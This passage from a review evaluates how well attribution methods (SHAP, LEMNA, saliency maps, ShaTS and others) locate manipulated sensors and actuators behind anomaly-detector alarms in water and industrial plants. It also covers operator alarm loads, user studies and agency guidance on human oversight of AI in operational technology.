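The neural detectors tested on SWaT can smear too. If a network predicts the flow partly from a falsified level, its prediction will be wrong even when the flow is normal. Fung and colleagues did not measure how much of the inaccuracy came from smearing and how much from real changes in the plant. An engineer can often tell the two apart by plotting the suspected signal next to its normal course, as Westerhuis and colleagues recommended. If the reading looks ordinary, the error probably came from another signal. If the reading has departed from its normal course,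 she should check whether another signal changed first.

### Valves, pumps and small manipulations

Accuracy also depends on what the attacker manipulates. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN, with a window that begins with the manipulation.

| Manipulated component | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Adjustable actuator | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
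| On/off actuator | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

All four methods did badly when the attacker had manipulated a valve or pump that can only be on or off. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat the state as an ordinary number. A saliency map, for example, measures what would happen if a fully open valve closed by one per cent, which such a valve can't do. The plants may also explain some of the difference, since the simulated process has valves that can be partly open, while SWaT's are either open or closed. The weakness matters in practice because many pumps only switch on and off, and the intruders in Colorado altered pumping cycles.

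Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones. The manipulations ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations, and for the neural networks the correlation between the logarithm of the size and the AvgRank was between −0.34 and −0.61. Attribution is therefore least reliable for small manipulations, which is where operators need it most, because they can easily spot a reading 30 standard deviations from normal without it. Accuracy also tends to fall when an attacker manipulates several signals at once.

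Because the methods have different strengths, the researchers scaled the raw errors, the saliency map and the LEMNA scores to a common range and added them. For actuators, they first multiplied the saliency and LEMNA scores by a weight β, because raw errors are poor at finding manipulated actuators. Suppose the three scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 for the tank's level and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 for its valve. With equal weights, the level ranks first with 0.9 to the valve's 0.7. With a β of 2.5, the valve's total becomes 0.1 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.6, and it ranks first.

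The combination beat each single method at most points in time, whether the attack's start was known or the time of the alarm was used instead. But the researchers chose β using the same attacks on which they measured the result, and the best value varied between 1.5 and 3.25. A utility without recorded attacks would have to guess β, and, as in the example, the guess can determine which component ranks first. The combination is also unlikely to improve the ranking of on/off valves much, because all the methods it combines rank them poorly.

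### Scoring whole components

*ShaTS* groups all the values from each sensor or actuator, which concentrates the attribution. In an attack on the chemical sensor AIT504, it gave that sensor 91.7 per cent of the attribution. Ordinary SHAP gave it 17.8 per cent and ranked a different chemical sensor slightly higher.

*ShaTS* reports 14 correct attributions out of 21 for its own method and 6 for ordinary SHAP, but its table of individual attacks shows only 13 and 5. The results from that table are sorted by target below.

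| Target of the attack | Attacks | Manipulated component ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 8 | 8 |
| One pump | 2 | 2 |
| One valve | 3 | 0 |
| Several components | 8 | 3 |

Attribution was again least accurate for valves. MV101 ranked below the level sensor of the tank it fills, and MV303 below a neighbouring valve. The third valve was not among the detector's inputs, so no attribution could have named it.

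An attribution can be wrong even when its percentage is high. In two attacks that manipulated pump P101 along with other components, pump P102 received 88.0 and 91.6 per cent, although the attackers had not manipulated it. Both pumps belong to the same stage, so an engineer would at least have gone to the right part of the plant.

These results aren't comparable with the 39 per cent in the larger test. The detector had trained on other records from many of the same attacks, and the scores are averages over all of an attack's test records, most of which an operator would not yet have when the alarm goes off.

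### Adding pairs of signals

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, start from the observation that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA give each signal a separate score, while the signals in a water plant act on each other. Their method works like LIME, but the simple model it fits to altered copies of the input is a factorization machine, which includes products of signals:

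ŷ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of signal i on its own, and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the weight of signals i and j together. A plant with 51 signals has 1,275 pairs, too many to estimate a separate weight for each from a few samples. The method gives each signal a list v of ten numbers, then calculates a pair's weight by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. That leaves 510 numbers to estimate for the pairs. A signal's final score combines its own weight with the weights of its pairs.

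| Method | AvgRank, all SWaT attacks | SWaT, several signals | WADI, one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.341 | 0.154 | 0.123 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.189 | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.117 |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0.366 |

The factorization machine did best on SWaT attacks that manipulated several signals, ranking a manipulated signal first in 25 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for SHAP. This is weak evidence, because only eight such attacks were detected and because all four methods did better on them than on SWaT attacks in general, the reverse of the usual pattern. Over all SWaT attacks, the factorization machine did worse than SHAP and LEMNA. Avdalović and colleagues did not include a ranking by raw error, which had beaten SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of the alarm in the larger test.

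Attribution accuracy varies more between plants than between most of the methods. SHAP ranked the manipulated signal first in 6 per cent of cases on SWaT and 71 per cent on WADI, where the test covered only attacks on one signal. A utility can't use either figure to predict how accurate SHAP would be at its own plant.

### Comparing with similar normal records

Conditional attribution compares an alarm with similar normal records. On average, its top three signals included 54 per cent of the manipulated SWaT signals, but results varied widely between attacks. In the full list of results by Mishra and colleagues, the top three included every manipulated signal in 17 of 36 attacks, some in five and none in 14.

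The method found valve MV101, which *ShaTS* had missed, but a second version that uses a different technique to search for similar records missed it too. Sensor AIT504 received more than 90 per cent of the attribution in one attack on it but was not among the top three in another.

Mishra and colleagues also varied the length of the window. The top three contained 59 per cent of the manipulated signals when the window held five records, but only 29 per cent when it held 200. We would expect this drop if a longer window includes more of the plant's reactions. The choice of detector mattered less, with results between 43 and 56 per cent for five neural networks.

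Their comparison also tested *ShaTS* with detectors trained only on normal data. Its top three contained just 39 per cent of the manipulated signals, whereas in its own study, where the detector had trained on the attacks, it ranked a manipulated component first in 13 of 21 attacks. That training may well explain part of the earlier success, although the detectors and windows also differed. Each method took about 22 seconds to explain one window of SWaT data, which is acceptable if the operator is going to wait half a minute anyway.

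Conditional attribution is the only one of these repairs tested on data from a working industrial plant, a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors for temperature, pressure and gas composition. Process engineers compared the attributions with past disturbances and plant logs, and judged that the attributions identified the correct groups of sensors in nearly all cases. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report the number of cases, and it is easier to identify the right group of sensors than the right sensor. One of the researchers works for Paul Wurth, the company that provided the data.

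The team also inserted artificial spikes, drifts and dropouts into the furnace data and reports that the method consistently found the altered sensors, but again gives no success rate. Editing one sensor's recording leaves every other signal unchanged. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA also looked excellent under that condition, but did worse when Fung and colleagues tested them on plants that reacted to the manipulation.

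### What would be different with a forest

A random forest with TreeSHAP would avoid some of these problems. It would not smear a fault as a contribution plot does, because an attack classifier doesn't reconstruct one signal from the others, and the interventional version of TreeSHAP gives no credit to a signal the forest doesn't use. On/off valves should also cause less difficulty, because TreeSHAP replaces an open valve with a closed one from the background data, never with a slightly closed one. But *ShaTS* does the same and still missed the valves, so this may not be enough.

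The spread of a disturbance through the plant could be a worse problem for a forest. The recordings label every record as an attack from the start of an attack to its end. If a false reading shuts down a stage after half a minute and the attack lasts ten minutes, 95 per cent of its records show a stopped flow. A test on the flow then separates attack from normal operation very well, so the forest gains little in training from also testing the false reading. TreeSHAP would correctly attribute the alarm to the flow, but the engineer would then go to a flow meter that works. Training only on the first minute of each attack might make the forest rely more on the manipulated signal, but it would leave even fewer attack records to learn from.

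## Do attributions help operators deal with alarms?

There is no direct evidence yet that attributions help operators respond to attacks. Practitioners want help with diagnosis, and a few have said that a short, reliable list of suspect signals would be very useful. But when researchers showed attributions to working control-room operators for a different task, most of the operators did not understand them at first.

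### From the alarm to a decision

Process alarms normally go to an operator in the control room. An alarm from an attack detector may go there too, or to a security operations centre, where analysts investigate suspicious activity on computer systems. Gnanasekaran et al. explain that such centres may monitor office systems, industrial systems, or both. An analyst who receives the alarm first will often have to phone the control room, because only the people there know whether a pump is supposed to be running.

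Someone then has to find the cause. In a small survey by Fung and colleagues, four of seven participants described detection as the first step, followed by manual investigation and correction. The operator might compare a suspicious reading with related signals, ask whether anyone is doing maintenance, and look up the problem in a runbook (written instructions). At least one check should not depend on the control-room screens, because the attackers of 2026 falsified some of those displays, as Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) also reports.

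Finally, someone decides whether to carry on, switch to manual control or stop the process. Control-room operators can usually stop it in an emergency, and automatic safety systems can do so without them. A precautionary shutdown often needs a manager's approval, and a security analyst rarely has the authority to order one. A chemical plant can lose days of production to a needless shutdown, and restarting it is also hazardous. At a waterworks, stopping the pumps can lower the pressure in the pipes, one of the harms attackers caused in 2026. A correct attribution could let the operator isolate one pump and keep the rest of the plant running.

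Engineers use "alarm" more narrowly than researchers who build detectors. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, uses a definition from industry standards in which an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* lists four things the operator needs to know: the cause, the corrective action, the time available and the consequence of doing nothing. An attribution gives at most part of the cause. If a tank's level scores 0.60 and its inlet valve 0.28, the operator knows where to start looking, but not that she has eight minutes to close a hand valve before the tank overflows.

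### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual limits on alarm rates come from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191. They put the highest manageable long-term average at 12 new alarms an hour for each operator, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. An operator can generally handle half that rate, about 150 alarms a day, without neglecting other duties, according to another article in the magazine. An article hosted by Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives typical targets and the levels at which a plant should act.

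| Measure, per operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | Below 288 | Above 432 |
| Alarms in ten minutes, on average | 1 to 2 | Above 3 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Below 1% | Above 5% |

These limits cover all of an operator's alarms, so an attack detector can use only a small part of the total. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would raise 86 false alarms a day, more than half of the 150 that an operator can comfortably handle. Each could also take longer to deal with than an ordinary alarm. An alarm for a low tank level identifies the tank and usually has a standard response, while a warning that "the plant looks abnormal" could have many causes.

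Average alarm rates also don't show the worst periods. An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. An attack can cause a flood. For example, if a false level reading makes a controller stop a pump, low-flow and low-pressure alarms may follow within a minute, and the detector's alarm becomes one of many. A ranking of signals could be most useful then, because operators don't have time to check everything, but some attribution methods become less accurate once a disturbance has spread. The detector should at least avoid adding to the flood. If six signals look abnormal, one alarm with a ranked list is easier to handle than six separate alarms.

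### Why diagnosis is the harder part

The best evidence on what practitioners need comes from *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), which reports 18 interviews with people who work on protecting these systems. They described three common tasks: raising alarms when something is abnormal, coordinating the response, and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. Most research on detectors has concentrated on raising alarms, but the interviewees often struggled with tasks that come after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. The researchers propose designing AI tools for those later tasks.

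Plants do not commonly use AI to detect attacks. In a poster on interviews with engineers, vendors and consultants, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) attributed this partly to limited data collection, low trust in vendors' technology and regulatory requirements.

Attributions can't do much about limited data. If a tank has no outflow meter, attributions can't identify the outflow as the source of an alarm. They might do more for trust. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) predicts that plant operators will turn off software the first time it produces false output that they cannot explain. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits what the interviewees said about vendors. If an attribution leads an engineer to a drifted transmitter, an otherwise inexplicable false alarm becomes a useful maintenance report, but if it leads her to a healthy valve, she has another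 reason to switch the detector off.

The researchers recommend interactive pilot projects to demonstrate how a model works. A utility could run the detector alongside its existing alarms for a few months, without relying on it, and have staff disconnect a transmitter or hold a valve in the wrong position when it is safe to do so. Staff would then see how often the ranking correctly located these faults in their own plant, which they cannot learn from published test results.

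### Seven people rate an imaginary display

In their preliminary survey, Fung and colleagues asked how long a list of suspect signals should be and how often it could be wrong. They showed the seven participants sample output for an attack on SWaT, with each signal's value, score and alert level. Participants then rated versions of the display from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The versions differed in how many of 34 signals they showed and in their miss rate, the share of attacks for which the list would omit the manipulated signal. The table gives the average ratings, with miss rates in brackets.

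| Signals shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | | | 2.43 (0%) |

A list of ten signals scored 4.29 with a 5 per cent miss rate and 1.57 with a 40 per cent miss rate. The full list never misses anything but scored 2.43, presumably because the operator still has to do all the searching.

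The researchers conclude that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 signals. The ratings don't clearly support this, because the longer lists also had lower miss rates. When both lists had a miss rate of 10 per cent, the five-signal list scored 4.14 and the twenty-signal list scored 3.14. The shorter list also scored higher at 30 and 40 per cent, and the two tied at 20 per cent. The longer list scored higher only at 5 per cent, by 0.14, a difference that one person could make by raising a rating one point.

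This doesn't prove that people prefer short lists either. Participants rated three miss rates together for each list length. Ten per cent was the lowest of the three for five signals but the middle one for twenty, so they may have judged each option against the others shown with it. Still, a utility has no reason to show twenty signals if a list of five would include the manipulated one just as often.

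One participant pointed out that the best length also depends on how much work each check takes. Looking at ten trends on a screen takes a few minutes, while visiting ten instruments across a large site could take half a shift. That participant favoured at most ten signals with few errors. Another wanted less information because investigating many false leads would take too much effort, while two others generally wanted more. Three participants complained that existing detectors already cause "wild goose chases".

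Current attribution methods perform worse than the versions that people liked. For the neural detectors tested on 156 manipulations, the ten highest-ranked signals left out the manipulated one in roughly 30 per cent of detected cases. This miss rate lies between those of two ten-signal versions that people rated 2.86 and 1.57 on average. The researchers expect operators to find their best combination of methods moderately useful. That is generous, because only one of the four versions with a medium miss rate, the one with twenty signals, averaged 3 or more.

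The survey had only seven respondents, too few to settle any of this. Four had used machine-learning detectors, for example, but even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share among practitioners could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people by email and LinkedIn. Most respondents had jobs in security, engineering or consulting, and the one "operator supervisor" worked with unmanned vehicles. None had used the display they rated. The survey is good evidence that some practitioners would reject an unreliable list, since two said so directly, but it can't show that a reliable list would help them find a fault faster.

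### Right decisions without the right reasons

People can often tell that an alarm is false without knowing what caused it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six alarms that had occurred weeks earlier in their own security operations centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was real or false and to write down why. They used their normal tools, without AI assistance.

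| Cause of the alarm | Type | Correct decisions, of 12 | Correct explanations, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for vulnerabilities | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable Wi-Fi link | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real | 10 | 4 |

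The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83 per cent. Calling every alarm false would already have scored 67 per cent. The analysts explained 57 of their correct decisions, and the researchers accepted 22 of these explanations, or 39 per cent, though the individual results in the table add up to 23. A footnote describes the Windows check as a real alarm, so the correct answer for that case is uncertain.

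The researchers judged the explanations strictly, rejecting "everything is normal", for example, because it gives no reason. They acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly, and most participants said they had too little time. But the differences between cases suggest that many didn't know the cause. Eight analysts explained the vulnerability scan, where the asset database identified the machine responsible, but only one explained the developers' traffic, which required knowledge of how the company works.

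Participants often complained of missing information. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database, but they had trouble finding it among thousands of entries. The analysts who did best compared several fields and looked for related events. More experienced or confident analysts did not reliably give better explanations. The difficulty of finding information is an argument for attributions, which put the most relevant signals at the top, but the study did not test any.

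Not knowing what caused an alarm may matter more in a plant than in an office network. An operator who correctly dismisses a false alarm but doesn't find the drifted transmitter that caused it will get the same alarm again.

It is unclear how far the results apply to plant operators, because all six alarms came from ordinary computers and networks, although the centre also monitors industrial controllers. Analysts and operators both face false alarms, time pressure and information scattered over several systems. But an operator knows one process well and can reason about it physically. If the inlet valve is open and nothing is leaving the tank, the level must rise, and no similar law connects the fields of a network log. The operator can also send someone to look at the tank. However, a wrong decision can flood a building, and the process keeps running while the operator thinks. Plant operators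 might therefore explain ordinary faults better than these analysts explained their alarms, but they would probably have more difficulty with attacks, which few of them have seen.

### What happened when control-room operators saw attributions

In the closest test with working operators, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2024) showed a neural network's forecasts to 14 control-room operators at a Swedish copper mine and a paper pulp mill. At the mine, the network predicted the copper concentration in flotation, which uses bubbles to separate the ore, and at the mill it predicted the Kappa number, a measure of pulp quality. The display included a table of each sensor's importance to the forecast.

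Most operators did not understand the table at first. Once they began using it, it led them to check the highest-scoring sensors first, as an alarm's attribution should. But those who knew less about AI often assumed that an important sensor caused the predicted change. Some couldn't see why past Kappa values mattered for predicting Kappa. Past values can help a model predict future ones whether or not they cause them, but operators are used to thinking about causes. At the mine, the table also listed inputs such as the day of the month, which puzzled operators used to working with pumps and reagents.

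Most participants also thought, wrongly, that the model adjusted its important inputs by itself to improve the results. A few believed it could change the process directly, for example by adjusting the reagents. This belief could be dangerous during an attack, because an operator who thinks the software is already correcting a valve may not correct it themselves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the confusion to the plants' existing automation, some of which calculates doses and applies them without an operator's approval.

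In another part of the evaluation in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered the forecast with paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only two of seven operators at one plant and two of six at the other used the explanations. The rest relied on the sensors they normally watch. At the mine, all eight operators struggled to find the information they needed, partly because the display left out sensors they usually consult.

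None of the operators had seen the display before, so they might do better after a week's practice. The evaluation took place outside the control room for safety reasons, and it involved forecasts rather than alarms. No group worked without the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations made anyone faster or more accurate. It does show that a display needs to explain what a score means and include the related signals that operators already use. For a suspicious tank level, the display could plot the inflow, outflow and valve position underneath.

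### Experiments with and without support

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant that did have comparison groups. Its four groups of 23 participants each received a different level of support. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, along with some staff who knew the process. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes the most advanced support, an AI panel that showed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm went off and a short version of the procedure to follow.

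Work with this simulator suggests that such support can improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that people may lose track of the overall situation as they come to depend on it. Unlike an attribution, which ranks signals, the panel names a cause and tells the operator what to do. Any improvement in performance may therefore come mainly from the shorter procedure. The simulated events were also failures rather than attacks, in which some readings would be deliberately false.

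The danger of relying too much on a ranking depends on what the operator does when the top-ranked signal turns out to be fine. In the test on 156 manipulations, the best detector ranked the manipulated signal first in 39 per cent of the cases it detected. An operator who finds nothing wrong with the top-ranked signal and moves on to the second loses a few minutes, but one who concludes that the alarm must be false could dismiss the other 61 per cent of detected manipulations. The second operator would have been better off without a ranking, because an unexplained alarm would at least have forced her to investigate.

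Warning people about a system's weaknesses may reduce this risk. In two experiments, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) compared people without AI support, people with it, and people with AI support who had also been told about a specific weakness in the AI. As the title indicates, this information improved joint performance. A plant display could add similar warnings, such as "this ranking is often wrong for on/off valves" or "provisional, wait 30 seconds". These would be easy to add, and tests on recorded attacks already show where they are needed.

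No published experiment seems to have compared operators who see attributions during an attack on a plant with operators who see only the alarm. Researchers could run one on a simulator, with working operators and a mixture of attacks, faults and harmless disturbances. One group would see only alarms, another would also see attribution rankings of realistic accuracy, and a third would see the same rankings with warnings about their weaknesses. The researchers would measure the time to find the right component, the number of needless shutdowns and the number of attacks that operators dismissed. Detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 40 to 60 per cent would take roughly 95 independent decisions in each group. Ten operators with ten alarms each would make 100 decisions, but more would be needed in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

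### What government agencies advise

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* addresses explanation and human oversight. Operational technology means industrial control systems and similar equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued the voluntary guidance. It covers AI in plants generally, from maintenance forecasts to language models, so little of it is specific to attack detectors.

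The agencies want owners to explore readable models, or tools that make AI decisions easier to understand, where possible. They warn that without explanations, errors are harder to diagnose and recovery can take longer. But they call it "an open question" whether current explanation techniques are adequate for industrial plants. Their guidance supports trying a readable detector, such as a small tree or GeCo's equations, though it doesn't require one or set a standard for how accurate attributions must be.

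The agencies are firmer on human oversight. They say people remain responsible for safety, and they advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. They say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If software only gives recommendations, they suggest handling these through the plant's existing procedures for approving changes. Under this advice, a detector can rank suspect signals but should not automatically shut down the highest-ranked pump.

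The agencies also want staff to be able to check AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. Independent checks are especially important for an attribution, because the detector and the ranking use the same data. If an attacker has falsified the level reading, recalculating the ranking won't reveal the true level, but a person can measure it with a rod.

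The agencies say owners should know how often a system raises false alarms compared with real ones. If a plant suffers one attack in ten years and its detector raises one false alarm a day, operators will investigate about 3,650 false alarms for each real one. Most of their experience with attributions will therefore come from faults and unusual operation. A display that helps with those is more likely to still be in use when an attack comes.

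Finally, the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may overlook problems it fails to detect and lose the skills to run the plant without it. They recommend training to maintain those skills. For alarm diagnosis, this could include regular drills in which operators trace a fault with the ranking switched off.
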